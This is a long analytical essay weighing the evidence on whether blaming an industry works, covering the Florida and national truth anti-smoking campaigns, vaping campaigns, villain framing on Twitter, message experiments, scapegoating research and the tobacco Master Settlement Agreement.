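Researchers can measure the effects of attacks on an industry more easily than the effects of the industry's own lies, because campaigners have run many anti-industry advertisements, and more in some places and years than in others. Most of the research is about teenagers and cigarettes.

The effect of anti-industry advertising is hard to isolate in California, where it began, because the state also added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes in 1989. Adult smoking there fell from 22.7% in 1989 to 18% in 1993, about twice as fast as in the country as a whole. Florida did not change its cigarette tax during its campaign, so a fall in smoking there is easier to attribute to the advertising.

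### Florida before and after the cuts

Florida's program started in 1998 with a $78 million budget. That September, researchers telephoned 1,800 Floridians aged 12 to 17 and asked on how many of the past 30 days they had smoked, "even just a puff or 2". They surveyed new samples five more times by May 2001. Within a year, 96% of respondents knew of the campaign and could identify its theme or slogan.

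The legislature soon cut the funding to $38.7 million in 1999–2000, then to $7.1 million, and in 2003 to $1 million, which in effect closed the program. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign*, used two more surveys, from 2004 and 2006, to measure youth smoking after the cuts. The table shows how the share of teenagers who smoked changed over each period, relative to its level at the start.

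| Period | All aged 12–17 | 15 and under | 16 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign running, 1998–2001 | −31.3% | −18.6% | −34.9% |
| After it ended, 2001–2004 | −14.6% | slight rise, not significant | −26.1% |
| 2004–2006 | +6.8%, not significant | +11.9%, not significant | +21.2% |

The rise among older teenagers after 2004 is the main evidence that ending the campaign did harm. Dietz and colleagues think the rise was delayed because the campaign's audience had to grow up. A 12-year-old who saw the advertisements in 1998 was 20 by the last survey in 2006, and the teenagers of that year had seen few of them.

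That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A fall of 26.1% followed by a rise of 21.2% still leaves smoking among older teenagers about 10% lower in 2006 than when the campaign ended. The rise is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, it could easily be due to chance. Dietz and colleagues had also predicted that smoking would rise once the campaign stopped. When it fell for another three years instead, they suggested that the campaign was still having an effect, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against their view.

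Florida's teenagers also kept seeing attacks on the industry, because the national truth campaign began in February 2000. In 2004, 64% of them could still identify the Florida campaign, though some may have been thinking of the national one, which had the same name. Other survey results followed the budget more closely. Distrust of the companies and intentions not to smoke both grew quickly in the first year, then levelled off or slipped after the first budget cut in June 1999. The national advertisements may later have sustained the distrust, but they don't seem to have sustained the intentions not to smoke.

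The telephone survey found a larger fall in smoking among older teenagers, but another survey found the opposite. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Florida Legislature Takes Step* quotes the state health department as reporting that smoking had fallen by 47% in middle schools and 30% in high schools since 1998. The school figures are probably more accurate for the youngest, because a 13-year-old talking on the family telephone may not admit to smoking.

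The Florida campaign probably did reduce smoking. Smoking fell by nearly a third in under three years, which is fast, and two years into the campaign Florida's teenagers were less likely than those elsewhere to have smoked in the past month. But the budget cuts are a poor natural experiment, particularly because Dietz and colleagues had no comparison state.

### The national campaign, market by market

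The national campaign had no control group, so researchers compared places that saw more of it with places that saw less. The United States has 210 television markets, and advertisers measure their coverage of each one in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the target audience an advertisement reaches multiplied by the number of times it reaches them. If an advertisement reaches 60% of a city's teenagers five times each, the city has received 300 points.

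The best-known estimate came in 2005 from a team led by Matthew Farrelly of the research institute RTI International. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates social programs, describes their method. They combined the rating points with Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12. Each student's score was the total truth advertising the school's market had received since the launch, and students surveyed from 1997 to 1999 scored zero. The team then estimated how the odds of having smoked in the past month changed with the score. They controlled for the student's grade, race, sex and parents' education, for the market's income, education and population, and for the state's cigarette prices and spending on tobacco control.

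With such a model, researchers can set every student's score to zero and calculate how many would have smoked without the campaign. Smoking fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%. Without the campaign, according to the model, it would have fallen by 5.7 points, to 19.6%. The difference is about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 young smokers. That is a large effect for an advertising campaign, but it also means that nearly four-fifths of the decline would have happened anyway. Cheryl Healton, a member of the research team, was president of the foundation that ran the campaign.

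Price is the most obvious possible confounder of the estimate. The settlement that paid for the campaign also made cigarettes more expensive, because the companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed it in November 1998, and teenagers don't have much money. A nationwide price rise can't explain why smoking fell faster in markets that saw more advertising, and the team controlled for price differences between states. But it could help explain why the national decline sped up from an annual 3.2% before the launch to 6.8% after it, which campaigners also cite as evidence that the truth campaign worked.

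A harder problem is that youth smoking was already falling. It had peaked in the mid-1990s, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids acknowledges, several years before anyone outside Florida saw a truth advertisement. The exposure scores could only rise over time, and they rose everywhere, so a high score partly reflects a later year. The model's estimate of the advertising's effect therefore depends on an assumption about how fast smoking would have fallen without it, which nobody can check.

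The advertisements didn't reach places at random either. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) points out that people in rural areas generally smoke more. If those areas also saw less of the campaign, the advertising would look effective even if it did nothing. Controls for income, education and population remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

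Farrelly's second study, in 2009, used a national sample of 8,904 young people interviewed every year from 1997 to 2004. For each year, the researchers estimated the chance that someone who had never smoked would try a cigarette, given all the truth advertising shown where that person had lived. An extra 10,000 rating points, or about 100 viewings for the average teenager, went with a 20% lower risk of starting. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, for instance, 6.8% started, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign. Such differences add up to 456,281 fewer young people starting between 2000 and 2004.

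The campaign's most famous number comes from that study. *truth® campaign prevents more than 300,000 young people from smoking*, a press release from the foundation, now called Truth Initiative, says the study found truth "directly responsible for keeping 450,000 teens from starting to smoke". The study found an association, from which the researchers calculated the number. It also counted a first cigarette as starting, and many people who try one never become smokers. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* (Weir, Cantrell and colleagues, 2018) quotes a separate estimate that the campaign of the early 2000s prevented nearly 170,000 "smoking careers", which is probably closer to what people imagine when they hear the larger figure. CrimeSolutions rates truth as "promising" and advises caution about the results.

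A later study with similar exposure data found no evidence that the advertising reduced smoking. In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) followed students who were in their last year of high school between 2001 and 2015. They added up the truth and state anti-smoking advertising in each student's market over 12 months, then checked who was smoking a year or two later. Of the 7,502 students who had never smoked at the outset, 4.5% had started, and those from markets with heavy advertising were no less likely to have started than the others. In one version of the analysis, which left out people with missing answers, they were more likely to have started.

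This doesn't refute the earlier work. Colston and colleagues think the advertising probably has only short-term effects, and that rating points measure exposure badly now that teenagers watch less television. They also counted state advertisements, many of which didn't attack the industry. But the result casts some doubt on the 2009 estimate, which includes people who didn't start smoking at 19 or 20, the ages at which Colston and colleagues found no benefit.

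### Philip Morris's version

Philip Morris ran its own campaign for teenagers, called "Think. Don't Smoke", from 1998 to 2002. It showed wholesome young people explaining why they chose not to smoke, and it blamed nobody. It was the second-largest national campaign on television at the time, so it is tempting to compare it with anti-industry advertising.

Davis and colleagues surveyed students in 83 schools in seven communities in 2000, 2001 and 2002. The foundation had originally planned the study as an experiment, in which researchers matched communities and randomly chose some to receive more truth advertising. The increase brought two of them to between 100% and 120% of the national average. This design provided a control group, which the national launch had lacked. Smoking and attitudes did not differ significantly between the communities that got more advertising and the others. Students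 in the communities that got more advertising were only slightly more likely to say they had seen it, so the experiment may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Davis and colleagues then compared individual students by how often they remembered seeing each campaign. Among those who didn't smoke at the start, students who often saw the truth campaign had 25% lower odds of becoming smokers than students who rarely or never saw it. Remembering "Think. Don't Smoke" made no difference to whether they started. But among students who had earlier said they wouldn't smoke soon, those who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76% higher odds of later saying they would.

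Remembering an advertisement is an imperfect measure of exposure to it, because a teenager who already dislikes smoking may pay more attention to an advertisement that makes fun of cigarette companies, and then remember it. The researchers controlled for students' earlier intentions, their friends' smoking, their taste for risk and whether they already knew the campaigns, which helps with this problem. But only 47% of the original 34,740 students completed all three surveys, and smokers were more likely to drop out, so the results depend on statistical weights to adjust for the missing students. One author worked for the foundation.

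Philip Morris's campaign is also a poor substitute for an honest campaign that doesn't attack the industry. The company sold Marlboro, the most popular cigarette among teenagers, and had little reason to make its advertisements work. Some researchers think cigarette companies deliberately chose messages that would have little effect. The comparison suggests that the truth campaign did better than a cigarette company's prevention campaign, which is weak evidence that attacking the industry works better than other approaches.

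### How much of it was the blame?

The truth campaign combined anger at the companies with frightening facts about smoking, a style designed for rebellious teenagers, and a large budget. If it worked, any of these could be the reason.

In the survey by Davis and colleagues, students at high risk of smoking who often saw the truth campaign had 29% higher odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start. Their odds of believing that one in three people who start smoking by 18 will die of it were 84% higher, and their odds of believing that a pack a day is risky were more than two and a half times as high. The campaign therefore seems to have taught these students more about health than about the industry. But many of them may already have distrusted the companies, in which case there were fewer left to persuade about the industry.

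A better comparison is "The Real Cost", a well-funded campaign that relied on health facts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, began it in 2014. Its advertisements were about tooth loss and stunted lungs, according to *Effects of a National Campaign on Youth Beliefs and Perceptions*. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed 5,185 young people and found that those with more exposure to the campaign had lower odds of starting to smoke. According to an estimate in US Tobacco Atlas' *The Real Cost*, the campaign kept up to 348,398 young people from trying cigarettes between February 2014 and November 2016.

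That is not far below the truth campaign's figure of 450,000, and it covers a shorter period, when fewer teenagers smoked. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and they have much the same weaknesses. But anyone who accepts the truth figure as evidence that blaming the industry works should also accept that a campaign can do about as well without blaming the industry.

In *Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries*, Hammond, Fong and colleagues (2006) distinguished blame of the industry from ordinary social disapproval among adult smokers. They interviewed 9,058 smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, and reached three-quarters of them again about eight months later. Smokers with strong anti-industry beliefs were more likely to intend to quit, but no more likely to have quit by the second interview. Those who felt that society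 and the people close to them disapproved of smoking were more likely to have quit. So were smokers whose anti-industry beliefs grew stronger between the interviews, but quitting may well have worsened their opinion of the companies. These results count against Garfield Mahood's hope of blaming the companies instead of making smoking unacceptable, at least for adults.

The most favorable assessment of industry denormalization is a 2012 review in Tobacco Control, a journal whose stated aims include studying the tobacco industry and its allies. The three reviewers examined 60 articles published by the end of 2010 and concluded that "a robust body of evidence" showed that the approach worked across whole populations. Most of the studies linked it to less smoking, fewer young people starting and more smokers intending to quit. In one, youth smoking fell nearly twice as fast in states with anti-industry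 campaigns as in states without them.

The review's details justify a more cautious conclusion. About two-thirds of the studies surveyed people only once or surveyed different people each time, so they can't easily show whether disliking the industry came before not smoking. All the smoking results were self-reported. The foundation had paid for 12 of the 17 studies of its national campaign. The reviewers left out California because they couldn't separate the effect of the attacks on the industry from that of the rest of the state's program, and they acknowledged that nobody had shown whether such attacks add anything once the other measures are in place. They included three randomized trials in which advertisements about the industry's manipulation failed to reduce intentions to smoke, and suggested that the trials had been too short to show an effect.

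The reviewers were not neutral about the industry. They were established tobacco control researchers, the lead author edited the journal, and they wrote of ending "the tobacco epidemic". That doesn't make them wrong, and few other people would have read all 60 articles. But it may explain why they argued that industry denormalization passes "the scream test", meaning that the companies wouldn't fight it so hard if it didn't work. Lorillard had good reason to object to a campaign that damaged its reputation, whether or not the campaign reduced youth smoking.

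*Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* (Freedman, Nelson and Feldman, 2011), a second review, also linked anti-industry campaigns to fewer young adults starting to smoke, but based this on only three studies. It found that cigarette taxes and smoke-free rules worked too. Youth smoking also kept falling when there was less truth advertising. By 2009 the campaign's funding had dropped by more than half from its 2001 peak, but the share of teenagers who smoked still fell from 23% at the launch to 9% in 2013. When the foundation relaunched truth in 2014, at a cost of $162 million over three years, it asked teenagers to be "the generation that ends smoking", which appeals more to pride than to anger.

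### Vaping campaigns

E-cigarettes, a new product sold by some of the same companies, gave campaigners a chance to test anti-industry advertising again, but they have mostly evaluated other messages. In *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*, Skran (2026) describes truth's vaping advertisements as exposing the industry's practices and the FDA's as focusing on health. Truth Initiative's *New study* names anti-industry sentiment as one of three promising themes for preventing vaping, alongside the risk of harm and social acceptability.

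But the first study to link one of truth's national vaping campaigns directly to less vaping, *Reducing e-cigarette use among youth and young adults*, examined a campaign about mental health rather than the industry, according to Truth Initiative's *truth campaign focused on mental health significantly lowered e-cigarette use*. The study used surveys of 18,377 people aged 15 to 24 from 2021 and 2022. Truth Initiative's earlier research had linked its vaping advertisements to anti-industry attitudes. *Effects of a Social Media Intervention on Vaping Intentions*, a randomized test on social media, found that such posts increased those attitudes and reduced intentions to vape only among people who already vaped.

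The largest recent estimate is for the FDA's health campaign, "The Real Cost." FDA (2026) announced in June that the campaign had kept 444,252 young Americans from starting to vape between 2023 and 2024. The study behind the estimate, *The Impact of "The Real Cost" on E-cigarette Initiation among U.S. Youth*, followed 3,408 people aged 11 to 18. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 73,639 to 814,866, and doesn't account for possible errors in the model.

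Skran reviewed 16 studies of how people respond to anti-vaping messages and favored messages about specific health harms and the chemicals in the vapor. Warnings that nicotine is addictive did worst. Those studies mostly asked people what they thought of a message, though, and people can't always tell what will change their behavior.

Vaping among high school students fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024. In 2019 an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping put more than 2,000 Americans in hospital and was in the news for months, while anti-vaping advertisements were running. *EVALI, anti-vaping advertising, quit attempts, and susceptibility* (Wang, Gamst and colleagues, 2026) treats both as possible causes of the decline. A teenager who quit vaping that autumn may have been angry at Juul, the leading brand, or may just have been frightened by news of the injuries.

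## What message experiments and social media data show

Population studies can't isolate the effect of blaming the industry. In an experiment, researchers can show randomly chosen people messages that differ mainly in whom they blame, but participants usually see just one message and answer questions soon afterwards. With social media data, researchers can watch huge numbers of people decide what to pass on, but can't control what those people see.

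### Villains on Twitter

In *Virality*, the economists Gehring and Grigoletto (2025) studied 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. To find out which tweets spread, they counted retweets, which pass a tweet on to another user's followers.

They treated each tweet as a very short story, using the "drama triangle", the idea that the core of a story is its characters and whether each is a hero, a villain or a victim. They had a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, label each character in the tweets with one of these roles or as neutral. In a tweet saying that oil companies are poisoning our children, the companies are villains and the children are victims. If a tweet says only that the Senate will vote on a carbon bill on Tuesday, the Senate is neutral. In a 2023 version of the project, Gehring and Grigoletto used supervised machine learning,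 in which a program learns from examples that already have labels. Either kind of program will mislabel some tweets, especially sarcastic ones, but random mistakes would usually make the differences between categories look smaller than they are.

Gehring and Grigoletto found that tweets with a hero got 56% more retweets than comparable neutral tweets, and tweets with a villain got 152% more. Adding a villain to a tweet that already had a hero or a victim also helped it spread. Tweets with human characters spread well too, which fits Gamson's view that people need human actors to be angry at.

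Emotional language doesn't fully explain the advantage of tweets about villains, which remained after Gehring and Grigoletto allowed for it, as well as for differences between authors and other features of the text. They couldn't allow for everything. For example, an activist may save the harshest tweets for days when followers are already furious, in which case the followers' mood would explain part of the advantage.

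These results are also less helpful to campaigners against oil companies than they seem, because their opponents can name villains too. One of the news articles that Otmakhova and Frermann coded cast environmental activists as villains, and many Americans on Twitter saw carbon taxes, or the politicians proposing them, as villains. The 152% figure covers villains in general. If both sides get the same boost, blaming a company may only keep a campaign level with its opponents.

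Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) argue in *The Psychology of Virality*, a review of research on why information spreads, that widely shared content is often not widely liked. They call this "the paradox of virality". People pass on things that alarm or annoy them, so organizers should be careful about using retweets to estimate how many supporters they have.

### What a single message changes

Gehring and Grigoletto also ran three online experiments, with 3,000 participants in total, to test how these stories affect readers. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the best result. They showed participants some of the most common and most widely shared combinations of character and role.

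Reading one such message changed what participants believed about the character and their "revealed preferences", the choices that showed how they felt about the character, as opposed to the opinions they reported. It did not change their support for specific policies. Participants remembered the characters and their roles better than people who read neutral messages did, but they remembered the facts no better.

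This pattern makes sense because reading that an oil company lied teaches people about the company. To support a carbon tax, they must also believe that the tax would reduce emissions, that it is worth the cost, and perhaps that the lie is the reason it doesn't exist yet. A story about the company's wrongdoing provides none of these beliefs. Messages can apparently achieve one of the goals in Kenny Bruno's 2016 agenda, establishing in the public's mind that Exxon is corrupt. The result on memory is less welcome to anyone who cares whether an accusation is accurate, since it suggests that many people who hear "Exxon knew" will remember that Exxon was guilty but forget what it was guilty of.

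The lack of an effect on policy support is weaker evidence than the effects on beliefs. Americans' opinions about climate policy closely follow their party and are hard to change by any means. An experiment of this size could also miss a small change that might matter across a whole country. We also can't infer the effect of a hundred messages from the effect of one.

A message's effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how well it persuades them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral message reaches 1,000 people and changes the minds of 20. A message with a villain that spreads 152% further reaches 2,520 people, so it can change as many minds by persuading only 8 in every 1,000. Blaming a company could therefore be a good way to change the public's view of it, even if each reader barely reacts. Wider reach doesn't help with policy, because the experiments found no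 effect there.

Other climate messages have also changed opinions more easily than actions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, a summary by the anti-misinformation group ScienceUpFirst, describes an experiment that tested many messages at once on 13,000 Americans. The messages could change beliefs about climate change but not donations to environmental causes. The most successful ones said that scientists agree people are causing climate change and warned readers about fake debates meant to hide that agreement. That warning is close to the charge against Exxon because it implies that someone is faking the debate. But it was combined with the statement about scientists, so its success can't be credited to the accusation alone.

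Stories about heroes have done better than their modest showing on Twitter might suggest. Jones (2013), in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change*, gave about 1,500 Americans either a list of facts about climate change or one of three stories written to suit different cultural outlooks. The story's hero strongly influenced how risky people thought climate change was.

A single story can even change what people do. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 US law that subsidized clean energy. Some participants learned about the law, and some also watched a short fictional story about people campaigning for climate policy. The information alone strengthened their belief that government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations and had no effect on their activism.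 The story strengthened that belief by 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for something so short. It also increased searches for information about climate marches by 54% and donations to lobbying groups by 19%.

The story supplied what Gamson calls agency, the belief that acting together works. Page and colleagues didn't compare it with a story about a villain, so their experiment can't show that hope moves people more than anger does. But it does make it less convincing to blame a message's failure on people having seen it only once.

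### Anti-industry advertisements in controlled tests

Pechmann and Thomas-Reibling (2003) counted more than 21 American states that paid for anti-smoking advertising aimed at young people in 2002, up from one in 1986. The states agreed that the choice of theme mattered but disagreed about whether to stress health, social life or the industry's marketing.

Stanton Glantz favored attacking the industry. In 1998, he and Lisa Goldman reviewed reports from 186 focus groups and concluded that advertisements about the industry's manipulation and about secondhand smoke were the most promising. Focus groups can show whether people understand and like an advertisement, but they are a poor guide to whether it will stop anyone smoking, because participants tend to praise messages that make them feel clever.

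A more rigorous test contradicted him. For *What to convey in antismoking advertisements for adolescents* (2003), Pechmann, Zhao and colleagues had adolescents sort 194 real advertisements, which produced seven common themes. They then showed advertisements to 1,667 adolescents and compared each theme with a control. Three themes made the adolescents less inclined to smoke: that smoking endangers other people, that smokers lead unattractive lives, and that appealing teenagers refuse cigarettes. Two other themes, the industry's marketing tactics and its selling of a deadly product, did not have this effect.

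The three successful themes all worked by convincing adolescents that other people would strongly disapprove of them if they smoked. Some of the other themes made the health risks seem more severe, but the adolescents didn't think the risks applied to them, so their intentions stayed the same. Hammond and colleagues found something similar among adult smokers: feeling the disapproval of others predicted quitting better than disliking the industry did. These findings are awkward for the truth campaign, whose designers had decided never to condemn smokers.

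In another trial, published in 2006, Pechmann and Reibling tested advertisements on 1,725 ninth graders. The advertisements that reduced intentions to smoke showed young people with serious diseases caused by tobacco. They worked on everyone except adolescents with conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent aggression and rule-breaking. They also made viewers more hostile to the industry. An advertisement about illness may therefore be why a teenager both dislikes cigarette companies and doesn't smoke, so a survey that finds the two together can't show that blaming the industry discourages smoking.

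The same difficulty affects a more recent experiment with adults. In *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages*, Zulkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 966 American smokers aged 18 to 30, all of them lesbian, bisexual or otherwise non-heterosexual women, a group with unusually high smoking rates. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either anti-smoking messages designed for LGBTQ people or general ones, four times over four weeks. Fewer than half of the advertisements attacked the industry.

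Intentions to quit rose by about 1.2 points on the study's scale in both groups, so the tailored messages were no better overall. Zulkiewicz and colleagues still report that the tailored messages increased intentions to quit indirectly, by making women think worse of the tobacco industry. These indirect effects were tiny, at 0.024 through beliefs about the industry and 0.034 through attitudes toward it.

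The title of their article overstates this finding. The researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the beliefs about the industry, so they had to infer the order of events from answers people gave at the same time. They also tested a model in which wanting to quit made women think worse of the industry, and it fitted the data about equally well. That order is plausible, because a smoker who has decided to quit has an obvious reason to think badly of the companies that sold her cigarettes.

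Zulkiewicz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Skurka and others that measured anger directly. Young adults from sexual and gender minorities became angrier at the tobacco industry after seeing anti-industry advertisements aimed at groups they belonged to than after seeing general ones. Telling people that a company targets them in particular seems to be a good way to make them angry. Skurka's team did not measure whether anyone wanted to quit.

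There is little controlled evidence on vaping. The randomized test on social media described earlier found that anti-industry posts changed intentions only among people who already vaped, which is not much use for prevention. The adolescents interviewed for *Developing a text-message library for tobacco prevention among adolescents*, a 2024 study, were especially keen to criticize tobacco marketing, and were surprised to learn that companies tailored it to their age group. They also wanted a softer tone toward people who use tobacco, to avoid offending them. But the researchers were collecting opinions to write text messages, and left later studies to test whether messages against marketing have any effect.

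### Why the trials and the population studies disagree

Farrelly's team credited the national truth campaign with about a fifth of the decline in youth smoking, yet in Pechmann's trials attacks on the industry had little effect. The trials may have been too weak a test. An American teenager in 2001 might have seen dozens of truth advertisements over a year, worn the campaign's T-shirt and repeated its jokes at school. The campaign's designers wanted to build a brand, which takes more than one sitting. The campaign also invited teenagers to rebel, and that invitation may be less persuasive when a researcher has asked them to watch it.

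The trials also differed from the best population studies in measuring intentions rather than smoking. What a 13-year-old intends is a weak guide to whether they will smoke two years later. The trials could therefore have missed a benefit of anti-industry advertising, if it prepares teenagers to refuse cigarettes they don't yet expect to be offered. They could equally have made ineffective social themes look successful, since teenagers may say they won't smoke because they have just watched attractive people refuse to.

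Age and temperament may also matter. The truth campaign targeted rebellious teenagers who like risk, but a trial in ordinary classrooms averages their reactions with those of students who would never have smoked. An advertisement could work well on those teenagers and still show almost no average effect. A trial large enough to examine them separately would fairly test the campaign's theory.

All of these explanations assume that the population studies are right and the trials missed something. But the population estimates are uncertain, so the trials may be right instead. A long, well-made anti-industry campaign probably had some effect, though it is unknown how much of that effect came from blaming the industry. No study has randomly assigned teenagers to years of such advertising and then counted how many smoked, and such a study is unlikely.

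### Blame as relief from guilt

Campaigners usually assume that blaming a company makes people more willing to act, but Iris Young thought it might make them less willing, by excusing everyone else. The psychologists Zachary Rothschild, Mark Landau, Daniel Sullivan and Lucas Keefer tested a similar idea in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012).

The researchers proposed that people blame a scapegoat to feel less guilty about harm they have helped to cause, or to regain a sense of control, because a harm with no clear cause is frightening and a culprit makes the world seem more predictable. They defined scapegoating as assigning someone an inordinate share of the blame, so the scapegoat may deserve some of it.

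In the first of three experiments, researchers told some participants that people like them were responsible for environmental damage and told others that its causes were unknown. Both groups then put more blame on a third party. Guilt explained the extra blame in the first group, and a weaker sense of control explained it in the second. In the second experiment, participants had a chance to restore their sense of being moral or in control before they assigned blame. As the theory predicted, each kind of reassurance reduced blame mainly when it addressed the threat participants had faced.

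The third experiment matters most for campaigns because it suggests that the same accusation may affect people differently depending on whether they feel responsible or helpless. When participants who had been made to feel guilty about climate change could blame oil companies, they felt less guilty and were less willing to act on it themselves. Participants who had read that the causes were unknown regained a sense of control when they had someone to blame.

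These experiments were small by current standards, and many social psychology findings from that period failed to hold up in larger studies. There seems to be no large, independent replication. Rothschild and Keefer's *A Cleansing Fire* (2017) reports similar results from five further studies. People who felt guiltier about a harm were angrier at the corporations involved and keener to punish them. Reading that their own group, rather than another, was at fault made participants feel guiltier and therefore angrier at corporations, and expressing that anger relieved the guilt. These results are less reassuring than an independent replication would be, because Rothschild and Keefer were both on the original team.

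ExxonMobil's advertorials told readers that their own demand for energy was causing emissions. If the finding is right, readers who believed this and felt guilty might have become angrier at ExxonMobil. This is speculation, and many readers may not have felt guilty.

The anger may still be deserved, but the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that angry people will act. However, the experiments measured willingness to act personally, and a campaign for a carbon tax needs people's votes more than it needs them to feel guilty about driving. Someone who feels absolved by blaming Exxon might drive just as much and still vote for the tax.

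### When dislike of big companies lowers support for regulation

Anger at companies can also work against a law intended to restrain them. Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025), in *Climate regulation’s effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, noticed that politicians and interest groups sometimes say climate rules fall hardest on heavy polluters, and sometimes say big companies with lawyers and cash adapt easily while small businesses struggle. In a 2022 Gallup poll that the researchers cite, 97% of Americans had a positive view of small businesses and 46% of big ones.

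In February 2023, Menon and colleagues commissioned two surveys of 2,000 Americans. The first asked which companies people thought would find climate rules easiest to follow. About 21% named large companies, compared with 29% who named companies that don't pollute much. Those who named large companies supported climate regulation less, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and income.

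The second survey was an experiment. The researchers told 800 people that new rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might shut down, and would do less harm to large ones. They told another 800 that the rules would be especially costly for heavy polluters, some of which might shut down, and would do less harm to cleaner companies. The remaining 400 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for new climate regulations on a seven-point scale.

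People who read about small businesses supported regulation less than people in either of the other groups. The table shows the difference in support between readers of the two texts, in points on that scale, by their opinion of companies. The researchers measured those opinions before the experiment and split respondents at the median, so "warmer" means only warmer than the median respondent.

| Opinion of companies before the experiment | Effect of the small-business text, compared with the polluter text |
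|---|---|
| Colder toward big corporations | −0.57 |
| Warmer toward big corporations | −0.31 |
| Colder toward oil and gas companies | −0.74 |
| Warmer toward oil and gas companies | −0.17 |

The text did the most damage among people who disliked companies, the people a campaign against Exxon would hope to recruit. The gap between the two oil and gas rows is statistically significant. The gap between the two rows for big corporations is less certain, because it is significant only after the researchers control for other differences between respondents.

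Menon and colleagues think people objected because the rules seemed to affect the wrong businesses. People who read about small businesses were somewhat more likely to agree that regulation may harm businesses that haven't done anything wrong. They were also more worried about their own jobs, but this self-interest was probably not the main reason, because the text didn't have a clearly different effect on employees of small and large firms.

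The polluter text, which told people that heavy emitters would pay and that some might close, did not significantly raise support compared with no message. The researchers suggest that most people already assumed this would happen. Support did fall when a message suggested that big companies would escape the consequences.

They warn that "Broad brush condemnation of big business may not serve the left's environmental goals." This goes a little beyond their evidence, because neither text condemned anyone. The experiment relied on people's existing dislike of big companies, and people who dislike big companies differ from others in many ways. A direct test would first attack a company and then describe a rule the company could easily afford.

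When the Trump administration moved to weaken limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells in 2019, ExxonMobil, Shell and BP wanted to keep federal limits, while many small drillers wanted them removed. A voter who has learned to see Exxon as the villain might reasonably distrust a rule because Exxon supports it.

### The experiment that is missing

To test Claudia Tebaldi's claim that outrage mobilizes people, researchers could give all participants the same facts about one harm, then tell one group that companies had concealed the danger, another that consumers' choices were responsible, and a third that competition and weak laws were. They could then measure participants' anger and their support for a particular policy. No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 seems to have made this comparison for tobacco, climate change or social media.

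Researchers know little even about the effect of the oil companies' own messages. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication looked for every peer-reviewed study published between 1988 and 2025 on how fossil fuel companies talk about climate change or how the public responds. It found 64, of which only eight tested the public's response. Those eight mostly measured what people thought of a brand and provided little evidence on whether the messages changed support for climate policy. Supran and Oreskes showed that ExxonMobil's advertorials turned attention to consumers, but there is hardly any evidence on whether readers came to want weaker laws.

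One older experiment covers part of the missing comparison. In *"Don't Tell Me What to Do"* (2020), Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland gave 1,915 Americans different messages about responding to climate change. Messages asking people to change their own behavior made them less willing to do so and less willing to support candidates who favored climate action. That is a reason to avoid lecturing consumers, but it isn't evidence that campaigners should blame a company instead, because none of the messages did so.

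## Which remedies followed, and what the blame left out

Policy histories can show which laws a long campaign leads to, but experiments on messages can't. Critics of these campaigns say the histories show that blaming a company leads governments to punish it and neglect measures that would do more good. To prove this, a critic has to show both that governments left out a useful measure and that the blame was the reason, because legislatures neglect many useful measures for reasons unrelated to campaigns.

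### Payments that depend on smoking

Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the tobacco companies pay the states according to how many cigarettes they sell. Slides prepared for the Kentucky Legislature list three yearly adjustments. Payments rise with inflation or by 3%, whichever is greater. They fall as shipments drop below their 1997 level, and they can fall further if the companies lose business to manufacturers that never joined the settlement.

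Ignoring the last adjustment, payments grow as long as sales fall by less than about 3% a year. Shames (2007) reported in *Tobacco Settlement*, testimony for the audit office of the US Congress, that analysts expected sales to fall by nearly 2% a year, so the states could expect more money each year even as people quit. Sales have recently fallen much faster. A 10% drop in sales with a 3% inflation adjustment cuts payments by about 7% (0.90 × 1.03 = 0.927). Colorado Legislative Council Staff report that the companies' sales fell by more than 10% in 2024 and that the state's 2025 payment fell by 7.2%, to $77 million.

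Critics are only partly right to conclude that the states now have a reason to keep people smoking. Each state receives a fixed percentage of the national total, so Colorado would lose very little if every smoker there quit tomorrow. A cigarette tax gives a state a much stronger reason to keep its own residents smoking, yet nobody accuses campaigners of distortion for supporting such taxes.

The settlement gave the states an interest in the financial health of the companies they had sued. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay more than $10 billion to smokers who said it had misled them about light cigarettes, and required the company to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. The company warned that posting the bond might make it miss its next payment to the states, worth $2.6 billion. Christine Gregoire, the attorney general of Washington State, who had helped negotiate the settlement,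 joined 36 others in asking the judge to set a bond that wouldn't endanger the payments. "My action today is not to bail out big tobacco," she said in a statement from her office.

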